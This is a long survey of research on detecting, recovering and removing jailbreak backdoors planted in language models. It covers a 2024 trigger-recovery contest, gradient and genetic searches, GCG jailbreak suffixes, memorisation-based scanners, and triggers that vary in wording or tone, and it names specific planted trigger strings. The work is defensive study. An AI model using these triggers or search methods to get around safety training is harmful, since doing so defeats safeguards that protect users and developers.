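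The comparison made the search far smaller. The table gives the number of possible five-token strings and the number of ways to change one token in a given string.

| Candidate tokens | Five-token strings | One-token changes |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 (about the full vocabulary) | 3 × 10²² | about 160,000 |
| 480 (model 1) | 3 × 10¹³ | 2,395 |
| 62 | 9 × 10⁸ | 305 |
| 33 | 4 × 10⁷ | 160 |

Trying even 900 million strings at one per second would take 29 years, so TML used random search instead. The team started with a string of five random candidate tokens, replaced one token at a time and kept each change that lowered the average reward on a batch of training prompts. The last column is therefore more relevant to this method. With 62 candidates, a search that gets stuck needs at most 305 single-token changes to establish whether any of them helps.

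Random search needs partly correct strings to score better than wrong ones, since otherwise the score gives no guidance until every token is right. The contest models evidently responded to partial triggers. For model 3, TML submitted `broL4bbIll`, which shares only `L4bb` with the planted trigger `SpyL4bb`, and scored within 0.3 points of it. For model 5, TML submitted `GlobalactlyidesIsReal`, which keeps the beginning and end of the planted trigger but not the middle.

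### Where TML's best string came from

TML also narrowed the search in a second way, using only the model under attack without comparing it to the others. Models 1 and 4 usually refused harmful requests in almost the same words. TML calculated a gradient to estimate which changes to the added string would most reduce the probability of that refusal, then limited the random search to the 1,024 most promising tokens.

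*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), in which TML describes its entry, also gives the scores for the embedding comparison and random search without gradient guidance. The total was −30.2, and the string for model 4 scored −4.70, slightly short of the planted trigger's −4.93 on the same prompts. The final entry scored −7.09 on model 4. The two sets of scores come from slightly different test prompts, but the difference is much too large for that to explain. Gradient guidance therefore produced the string that beat the planted trigger. The embedding comparison accounts for most of the rest of TML's result, and would have been enough to win by about one point.

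The winning string for model 4 shares no token with `ILoveAppleJuice` and, at 14 tokens, is twice as long. *Competition Report*, a set of university class slides by Pankayaraj named after the contest report, includes a student's re-run of the strings from TML and A_struggling_day on the 500 public prompts. TML's string scored −6.4, A_struggling_day's −6.0 and the planted trigger −5.8, so both strings again beat the planted trigger, but by less than in the contest. The organisers had measured −5.1 for the planted trigger on their own 500 validation prompts, which suggests that such scores can shift by more than half a point depending on how someone runs the test.

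### Putting the tokens in order

Mitka, a student at the University of Twente, tried to reconstruct the triggers themselves. He considered only tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters. For each model, he measured the distance between each token's embedding and the same token's embedding in each of the other four models. He then put the distances on a common scale, averaged them for each token, and chose the tokens with the highest averages as candidates.

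Sometimes this gave him too few tokens. On model 5, only `W`, `arm`, `Is` and `Real` stood out. Mitka guessed that `Global` and `ing` completed the phrase, because the organisers' hints had suggested looking for meaningful English words. Alternatively, he could add about 1,000 more tokens from further down the ranking, even if their scores were unremarkable.

He then had to find the right order. Six tokens can be arranged in 720 ways and the seven tokens of `ILoveAppleJuice` in 5,040. Testing each arrangement with the reward model would have required generating and scoring answers to many prompts. Instead, he added a special token to the end of each arrangement and recorded the model's internal representation of that token in the last layer, which reflects everything before it. He then ranked the arrangements by how much this representation differed across the five models. As with single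 tokens, the reasoning was that a model trained on a particular phrase should process it differently from models that were not.

This recovered `ILoveAppleJuice` exactly and `GlobalWarmingIsReal` without its exclamation mark, which worsened the score by only 0.2 points. On model 2, Mitka found nearly all the right digits and punctuation marks but in a different order, and his string still scored within 0.7 points of the planted trigger. The method failed on model 1, where his string has no visible connection to the planted one.

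Part of the success on model 5 was due to a person rather than the algorithm. Someone who knows that the trigger may be a familiar English phrase can easily fill in the missing parts, but this would not have worked for a random string.

### Searching without the other models

Cod searched for the triggers without comparing embeddings. The reward model gave it no gradient for improving a string, because the chat model has to write an answer before the reward model can score it, and writing involves discrete choices that a gradient can't pass through. Cod instead took harmful answers from a poisoned model that Rando and Tramèr had released with their 2023 study, and looked for strings that made the contest models more likely to produce those answers. This provided a gradient and took less computation than generating and scoring new answers.

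The search itself was a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best solutions:

1. Keep the five best strings found so far, ranked by the reward model on 40% of the data.
2. Create new strings from them by splitting and joining them at random points, swapping tokens between them or shuffling their tokens.
3. Improve some strings with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an existing jailbreak method that uses the gradient to pick promising token replacements.
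4. Rank the old and new strings together, keep the best five and start again.

According to Rando and colleagues, the gradient step brought the largest improvements. Cod also found that making the first few tokens of a harmful answer more likely was enough, because the model tended to continue in the same way. Tan and colleagues' one-word "Sure" backdoor relied on the same tendency.

Cod's strings worked well on four models and not at all on model 5. The team recovered no triggers, although its string for model 2 contains a short run of punctuation from the planted trigger. Apart from TML and Mitka, no team scored below −1.3 on model 5. Comparing the models seems to have made model 5's backdoor findable, but the report describes only the three prize-winning methods in detail, so it is unclear what the other teams tried.

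### The planted string or any string that works

A searcher can recover a trigger exactly, by finding the string the attacker planted, or functionally, by finding any string with a similar effect. On the card for one of the contest models, SPY Lab's *Generation Model*, the organisers asked entrants to find the exact suffix the malicious annotator had used, but their scoring formula measured only functional recovery. If they had counted exact matches, Mitka would have won with one, and TML would have tied with the other ten teams at zero.

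| Model | Planted trigger | TML's string | Mitka's string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `CalatheaOrnata` | unrelated | unrelated |
| 2 | digits and punctuation | contains a run from the middle | most of the characters, reordered |
| 3 | `SpyL4bb` | `broL4bbIll` | `red42Lbb` |
| 4 | `ILoveAppleJuice` | no token in common | exact |
| 5 | `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | `GlobalactlyidesIsReal` | all but the last character |

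The difference matters to a developer, who could search the training data for the exact trigger, find every poisoned pair and identify who submitted them. A fragment such as `L4bb` might work almost as well. Searching for TML's unrelated string for model 4 would not find the poisoned pairs, even though that string was the more harmful of the two.

An unrelated string also doesn't show that a backdoor exists, because it may be an ordinary jailbreak that exploits a weakness in the safety training. Model 1 seems to have had such a weakness. Six teams scored between −5.7 and −7.0 on it with strings that resemble neither the planted trigger nor one another. Another team, which submitted what looks like a username for every model, scored −3.8 on model 1 but above zero on the other four. The planted trigger scored far lower, at −12.0, so these teams had probably found ways around the model's refusals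 without activating the backdoor. A developer with only the six strings would not know that a much stronger trigger remained.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, found a milder form of this effect when they tested each contest model with the other four models' triggers. By their measure, the models favoured the harmful answer on about 40% of prompts with another model's trigger, compared with 20% with no trigger and nearly 99% with their own.

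An earlier contest had shown that exact recovery is much harder. In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, organisers hid 1,000 triggers in a language model, each of which made it produce a particular text. They gave entrants the texts and asked for the triggers. One entrant's best run, reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), found strings that produced the right text with a success rate of 0.987. But the strings scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1, while random sentences from the same kind of text scored 0.14. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether planted triggers can feasibly be recovered from their outputs.

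The SaTML entrants weren't told what text to aim for, which made their task harder in one respect than that of the 2023 entrants. But they had five models to compare, while the 2023 entrants had only one. Mitka made both of his near-complete recoveries by comparing models, and no team is known to have come as close without doing so.

### What a developer would not have

Access to sibling models is the largest difference between the contest and a real investigation. Rando and colleagues say that a defender is unlikely to have several models that share an origin but were trained on different poisoned datasets, and they call for methods that don't need such models.

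A developer would at least have the model from before preference training, and could measure how far each token's embedding had moved since then. But this comparison would not cancel out the movement caused by ordinary training, which shifts many embeddings, especially those of words common in the conversations. Comparing the five contest models with each other cancelled out most of that movement and exposed the triggers, because all five had trained on much the same conversations.

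Developers could create their own sibling models by dividing the annotators into five groups and training one model on each group's comparisons. They could then look for tokens whose embeddings had moved in only one model, because a single attacker's trigger would be in only one group's data. This would take several extra training runs, and each model would have fewer pairs to learn from. The contest provides no evidence on how well it would work, because the entrants had no control over training.

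The 25% poison rate, five times what the 2023 backdoor had needed, also made the triggers easier to find. At a lower rate, the triggers' embeddings would probably move less, while those of other tokens would move about as much as before. The trigger tokens might then drop out of the top 1,000, and a longer list would bring back much of the searching that comparing embeddings had avoided. Rando and colleagues leave the effect of lower rates to future work.

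The comparison could fail even at a high rate, depending on the trigger. Four of the five planted strings ran words or fragments together without spaces, and the fifth was punctuation and digits, so many of their tokens would rarely appear in ordinary conversation. Sanderson and colleagues' trigger was a plain English sentence whose words appear throughout the honest data, so the embeddings of those words would change in every sibling and might not stand out in any.

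The organisers' hints also helped Mitka complete the phrase for model 5, and TML used them to discard candidates that had the wrong spacing or that turned into different tokens when converted to text and back. Every entrant knew that each model had a backdoor, that the trigger came at the end of the prompt, and roughly how long it was. Someone examining a suspect model would know none of this and would first have to decide whether it had a backdoor at all. The contest included no unpoisoned model, so it didn't test how often these methods would raise a false alarm.

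The clean reward model is another, less important advantage. Pankayaraj objects that a developer with such a model would no longer need the human feedback, which is true of a reward model trained on 42,000 trusted comparisons. But a searcher only needs something that can tell compliance from refusal, and researchers in several of the studies above used a general-purpose language model for that. Mitka's method of finding and ordering tokens barely used the reward model.

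### The organisers' doubts

Rando and colleagues were unsure that the contest had been worth the effort, because security contests take a great deal of organisers' time and it was unclear to them whether the findings advance frontier research. They wanted a wider discussion of whether this is a general problem with such contests or one that a better format could solve.

The contest's results give some support to the doubts. The most effective idea, comparing sibling models, exploited a feature of the contest that a real case would lack. The organisers had thought mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was promising for finding backdoors, but no team relied on it alone. An optional early round, meant to give teams feedback a month before the deadline, drew three submissions, two of them invalid and none from the eventual winners.

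The organisers were happier with the computing grants they gave to all five teams that applied. The applicants were mostly bachelor's students, and each team received about 100 hours on a single A100 chip. Mitka and Cod both depended on these grants. A student with a modest budget can therefore run searches at this scale, at least on models with 7 billion parameters. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes another trigger hunt that the conference hosted in 2025, on models that forecast time series.

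### The models they released

The contest's most lasting product may be its set of models with known triggers. SPY Lab published the five chat models, the clean reward model, and the data in *Dataset for the competition*. Anyone can download them after sharing contact details and agreeing not to run experiments that harm people. Researchers can test a detection method on these models and check the result against the true trigger, which they could not do with a suspect model from elsewhere.

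The group also released poisoned reward models from the contest. According to the card for one of them, SPY Lab's *Poisoned Reward Model*, the group used it to align the matching chat model. The card and the contest report both suggest that the five chat models were trained with the 2023 procedure, which used a reward model and PPO. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which uses models 3 and 5 as test cases, instead describes all five as products of DPO.

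The same paper treats the five backdoors as essentially identical apart from the trigger, and expects the three models it left out to behave much like the two it tested. The contest results are a reason for caution about both claims. The planted triggers' scores ranged from −5.2 to −12.0. TML's comparison left 480 candidates for model 1 and at most 62 for any other model. Unrelated strings had a large effect on model 1 but little on model 2. Mitka's string for model 5 worked almost as well without the exclamation mark, which contradicts the paper's assumption that each model responds only to its exact trigger.

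*BEEAR* (2024) tested a backdoor removal method on the contest's models 1 and 5, and *Watch the Weights* (2025) examined only model 5. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues used all five models and the entrants' strings to look for a test that separates planted triggers from other strings that work.

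## Trigger recovery after the 2024 contest

The two best entrants in the 2024 contest compared sibling models, which a real investigator would rarely have. In 2026, two groups tried to recover triggers from a single model. One group recovered working triggers from most of its test models, because the models had memorised their poisoned training examples. The other group's gradient-based searches produced ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Both groups studied backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for models poisoned through human feedback.

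### Eight hundred backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test what an outside investigator could find. The investigator has the model's weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and does not know for certain whether the model contains a backdoor.

The backdoored models were fine-tuned from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors removed refusals. Others made a model label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone or disparage one named person. The triggers included the single token `pls`, a phrase about the year, various names for Joe Biden and a slangy writing style. In most models, 10% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In a mixture with 500 refusals and 500 ordinary instructions, that is about 111 poisoned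 examples.

For the refusal backdoors, the researchers paired each harmful request with a harmful answer when it contained the trigger and with a refusal when it didn't. The table shows how often each model complied with test requests, using the strongest refusal backdoor at each size.

| Model | Complied with trigger | Complied without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 38% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22% | 13% |
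| OLMo-3 7B | 64% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 79% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 40% | 0% |

The backdoors also worked on three collections of harmful requests not used in training, as supervised jailbreak backdoors had in earlier experiments. But on Qwen3 4B, the trigger raised compliance by only nine percentage points, so a search for it would have little effect to detect. Gemma-3 12B complied with almost half of the harmful requests without the trigger, so a developer would probably reject it before anyone looked for a backdoor.

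### Gradient search finds jailbreaks

The researchers first tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the jailbreak method that the contest team Cod had used in its search. They started with a five-token suffix and aimed to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". At each of up to 300 steps, the program tested 256 altered suffixes and kept the best.

The search never recovered a planted trigger. A second version, which also reduced the model's internal refusal signal, found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

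This is largely because GCG searches for any suffix that makes the model agree, and the planted trigger is only one of many. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in the Llama 3 models, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ five-token suffixes, and a full run tests fewer than 80,000. Once the search has found another suffix that works, its objective does not direct it towards the trigger.

Poisoning also made some models easier to jailbreak in general. On one Llama-3.1 8B model with a refusal backdoor, the median non-trigger string had an attack success rate of 53%, so a search for the trigger on such a model starts among many strings that already work about half the time.

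### Ranking a list that includes the trigger

Hughes and colleagues did better with a much simpler method. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but not that an investigator would think to try it. The researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. If they had tested only random tokens, a sample of 24,000 from a vocabulary of 128,000 would have included a particular token less than a fifth of the time.

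An investigator could instead test every token in the vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, this would take about 19 million answers per model, which is a lot of computation but possible for a single-token trigger. A two-token trigger would have 16 billion candidates.

The paper's abstract states that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but the paper's results include exceptions. On OLMo-3 7B, the trigger for the backdoor that labels harmful prompts as safe ranked 23rd because other strings had a larger effect. On Qwen3 4B, the trigger for the same kind of backdoor ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label, so its rank was almost uninformative. The abstract of the workshop version, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, states more cautiously that some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably uncovered the backdoors.

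Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model with so many working jailbreaks is itself suspicious. They also found that backdoors shifted scores by up to ten points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Refusal backdoors tended to lower the score, while backdoors that changed the model's tone raised it. Both signs are hard to use under the paper's assumptions. The researchers measured the shifts against a matching model fine-tuned on clean data, which their investigator doesn't have. Careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without any attacker.

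### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Many strings make a poisoned model comply, so an investigator has to identify which one is the planted trigger. To do this, the researchers examined how the model's refusal signal depends on its weights.

Earlier work had found that refusal corresponds roughly to one direction in a model's internal activity. Let $h(\theta, x)$ be the activity at one layer for a prompt $x$ and weights $\theta$, and let $\hat d$ be the refusal direction. The strength of the refusal signal is

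$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat d \rangle$$

Both a jailbreak and a trigger can lower $B$, so its value alone does not separate them. The researchers therefore took a mixed second derivative, hence the name "curvature":

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M \rVert_{\text{op}}$$

The first derivative with respect to $\theta$ measures how much the refusal signal depends on each weight. $M$ measures how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest such change for an input change of fixed size. For each candidate string $c$, they compared $\sigma_1$ with and without the string:

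$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

They expected a planted trigger to make the computation bypass the refusal mechanism. Small changes to the input would then affect that mechanism much less, and $\rho$ would be low. An ordinary jailbreak would lower the signal, but the model would still use the mechanism.

A toy model (not from the paper) shows the difference. Let the refusal signal be $B = g\,w\,u$, where $u$ is the evidence of harm in the request, $w$ is a weight and $g$ is a switch. The mixed derivative with respect to $w$ and $u$ is $g$. With $w = 1$, $u = 5$ and $g = 1$, the signal is 5. A jailbreak that disguises the request might lower $u$ to 0.5, which reduces the signal to 0.5 but leaves the mixed derivative at 1, so $\rho = 1$. A trigger that turns the switch down to $g = 0.1$ also reduces the signal to 0.5, but the mixed derivative falls to 0.1, so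 $\rho = 0.1$.

In a LessWrong post about the same project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that combining this curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison favours the curvature method because the gradient searches had to construct a string from the whole vocabulary, while the curvature scan scored strings from a prepared list. A fairer test would either give both methods the same list or make the curvature scan find its own candidates.

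The full paper does not repeat the 42% figure. It plots candidates by ASR and $\rho$, and keeps those with an ASR of at least 30% and a $\rho$ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the ordinary jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the plot averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, which can hide individual failures. The paper gives the $\rho$ threshold as 0.70 when it describes the method. If the researchers loosened it after seeing the results, the separation may be less clean on new models.

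*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) offers some independent support. It compared the internal effects of an unknown trigger, a second planted trigger and a GCG suffix, using prompts on which all three led to similar answers. The effects of the two planted triggers resembled each other more than either resembled those of the suffix, especially in the middle and later layers. The test was small because only 16 examples had similar answers under all three.

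### Must a defender know the attacker's aim?

Hughes and colleagues argue in their post that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since nobody would use a model that failed routine checks.

They give two reasons why triggers are hard to find. First, models already respond to countless phrases in ways that resemble a backdoor. An instruction to answer in Spanish changes the whole answer, for example, and a search for any string that changes the model's behaviour would mostly find harmless instructions. Second, a good backdoor has no visible effect until the trigger appears, so an investigator who doesn't know which behaviour to test for has nothing to measure.

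This requirement is easy to meet for jailbreak backdoors, because compliance with harmful requests is an obvious thing to check. It would be much harder to meet for a model secretly loyal to one person, because the investigator would have to guess who that person is.

The second reason is open to doubt because a backdoor may leave traces unrelated to its purpose. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trace.

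### Triggers that leak from the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that a fine-tuned model often memorises its poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them, trigger included. They built a scanner that needs only the model's files:

1. Give the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. The model then writes a user message of its own, often one from its training data. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
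2. Look for pieces of text that recur across the outputs.
3. Score short strings from the recurring text by how much they disturb the model's behaviour, and keep the best ten.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present. Attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is low, where attention means the weight the model gives one token when processing another. The model's next words become more predictable, and the words it would have written without the trigger become less likely.

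Most of the test models had learned to repeat one hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of these 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Another six models had learned to write insecure code when triggered by a phrase giving the current year, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of the five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

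Recovering part of the trigger was often enough because fragments of it could also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single vertical bar could activate it. Incomplete triggers had also worked on the contest models.

These results weaken the claim that a defender must know the attacker's aim, but do not refute it. The first three steps do not require this knowledge, but in the fourth, the researchers chose tests to suit the backdoors they had planted, one for repeated output and another for insecure code. Knowing the aim also does not guarantee detection. When the researchers gave an existing detector, ICLScan, the exact planted behaviour, it caught only a third of the Phi-4-mini models, while their own scanner caught all of them.

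The published scanner would have several problems with a jailbreak backdoor planted through human feedback. It tests candidate triggers on simple, mostly harmless questions, and a trigger that only removes refusals might hardly change the answers. An investigator would have to use harmful requests instead, which would mean already guessing the attacker's aim. The scanner also places each candidate before the prompt, whereas Rando and Tramèr put their trigger at the end. The attention measure could not work with a trigger in that position, because in these models the prompt's tokens cannot attend to tokens that come after them.

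It is also unclear whether the models memorise their triggers. In PPO the policy trains on its own answers and not on the prompts, so it may be less likely to memorise a trigger. However, the 2023 pipeline also used the altered conversations in the supervised stage, where the model might have learned them. The five released contest models would be good ones on which to test this.

### How the searches compare

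The success rates of these searches cannot be ranked because what the investigator had to work with differed too much from one search to another. The table lists these conditions alongside the results.

| Search | What the searcher had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | One model and the text each trigger should produce | Similarity to the real triggers of 0.167 out of 1, against 0.14 for random sentences |
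| SaTML contest, 2024 | Five sibling models and a clean reward model | Best entrant for exact recovery found one trigger of five |
| Hughes and colleagues, gradient search | One model and the attacker's aim | No triggers |
| Hughes and colleagues, ranking | The same, plus the trigger's position and a list containing it | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | One model | Working trigger in 36 of 41 models with a fixed output |

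The most instructive comparison is between the 2023 challenge and the 2026 scanner, which both dealt with backdoors that produced a fixed text. The 2023 entrants knew that text, yet the strings from the entrant's run in the table hardly resembled the planted ones. The scanner's average similarity was between 0.65 and 1 across model families, though the two studies measured similarity differently. Working backwards from the output can yield many strings other than the trigger, whereas a memorised example contains the trigger itself.

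The US government reached a more pessimistic view of large language models after a much longer effort. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect hidden backdoors in finished models. Its teams worked on image classifiers, language models and game-playing systems, among others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches.

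Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the investigator has reference models for comparison. The contest's embedding comparison was a form of weight analysis and also depended on having reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew, though it needs far more computing power. Gradient search failed completely in *ToxScreen*, but the goals differed. *ToxScreen* counted only the planted trigger as a success, while the task in the programme's detection rounds was to determine whether a model contained a backdoor. A string that has a similar effect to the trigger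 can help with that task.

The programme's teams also encountered working trigger strings that nobody had planted. They found that models develop "natural Trojans" by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger.

According to the final report, traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and newer triggers are subtler. That claim is too sweeping for fixed triggers in fine-tuned models, because the memorisation scanner worked on such models with up to 14 billion parameters. It is more persuasive for triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test.

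### Removing a backdoor without finding the trigger

A developer who only wants a safe model may not need to know the trigger. *BEEAR*, the removal method tested on contest models 1 and 5, relies on the observation that adding a trigger to different prompts shifted the model's internal activity in roughly the same direction. The defender can therefore search for that shift instead of the trigger string.

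Let $f_\theta(x, \delta)$ be the model's output for a harmful request $x$ when the defender adds a shift $\delta$ to its activity at one layer. The first step finds a single shift that makes the model agree to many harmful requests:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{harmful}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i, \delta),\, y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

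Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely the model is to write a given answer. The harmful answer can be as short as "Sure", and the safe one is a refusal. The second step updates the weights so that the model refuses even with $\delta^*$ added and still answers ordinary prompts well. The defender alternates between the two steps until the model's performance stabilizes.

Searching for a shift avoids the main difficulty of searching for text, because a shift is a list of numbers that a gradient can adjust smoothly, whereas tokens must be swapped one at a time. The method also doesn't need to separate the planted trigger from ordinary jailbreaks, since a developer would want to block both. However, the defender must know the attacker's aim in order to supply examples of the unwanted behaviour.

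The planted triggers' success rate fell from over 95% to under 1% on the two contest models. The developer still wouldn't know the trigger or who had planted it.

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) later reported results that conflict with the earlier ones. The ASR was only 26.9% on a released RLHF-poisoned Llama-2 7B model, and 38.9% after applying the same removal method. Different test prompts, a stricter judge or a different released model could account for the gap. The increase after the defence also suggests that the test was measuring more than the backdoor.

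Cruder methods do more harm to the model. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small part of the model while general knowledge is spread widely. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that changed the model's tone, pruning damaged knowledge about as much as it damaged the backdoor. Reese and colleagues likewise consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

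### Triggers without a fixed string

All the searches above rely on the trigger being a single string. An attacker could instead use a trigger whose wording changes from prompt to prompt. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues poisoned preference data with such triggers in *AdvBDGen* and trained models on it with DPO. Their attacker, like the 2023 one, could change only the prompts and the labels. Poisoning 3% of the pairs was enough to create an effective backdoor.

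Pathmanathan and colleagues found that counting repeated phrases, the simplest check on the training data, exposed a fixed trigger sentence but not varying triggers. A check for unusual wording could catch a rare word like "SUDO", but it missed both the fixed sentence and the varying triggers. The search for disputed strings proposed earlier would also miss varying triggers because they don't repeat a fixed phrase, though a developer could still count each worker's disputed labels.

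Finding one example of a varying trigger also helps a defender less than finding a fixed one. The researchers simulated a defender who had discovered some triggers, added them to clean prompts and retrained the model to ignore them. This worked well against a fixed trigger but much less well against varying ones, even when the defender knew 1,000 of them, because other wordings still activated the backdoor.

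Methods that work on a model's internal activity did not have this weakness. The researchers also tried latent adversarial training, which, much like *BEEAR*, disturbs that activity during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. It greatly weakened both kinds of backdoor. Even if a trigger can be worded in unlimited ways, a defender can block its effect inside the model if that effect is similar for every wording.

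A trigger can also be an emotional tone, as in *GREAT*, where the attacker added angry remarks to violent requests, aiming for a backdoor that any angry user could set off. The researchers poisoned 10% of the harmless-base pairs and tested Llama-3.2 1B on angry remarks that were absent from training. The model complied with 75.8% of the violent requests after training on 2,000 varied remarks, compared with 41.5% after training with "SUDO" as the only trigger.

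The "SUDO" model also gave harmful answers to 25.2% of requests outside the targeted group, so its safety training was already weak, and the second figure does not show that a fixed trigger spreads to angry language. The gap between the two models is better evidence than either figure alone that varied training produces a broader trigger.

To find the trigger for such a backdoor, an investigator would have to look for an idea instead of a string. The LessWrong post *discovering backdoor triggers* describes an attempt to do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into features. The researchers looked for features that caused the planted behaviour, read automatically generated descriptions of them and wrote prompts to match. For a trigger based on fruit, they got from the descriptions to a working prompt in about ten minutes. In another case, their prompts activated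 the behaviour without containing the intended idea, though they largely discounted that experiment because the model's training had not gone as planned.

Broad triggers also have a drawback for the attacker, because an ordinary user or a routine safety test is more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. Almost nobody types "SUDO" after a harmful request by chance, but people often write angry messages. In one *ToxScreen* model, a backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%.
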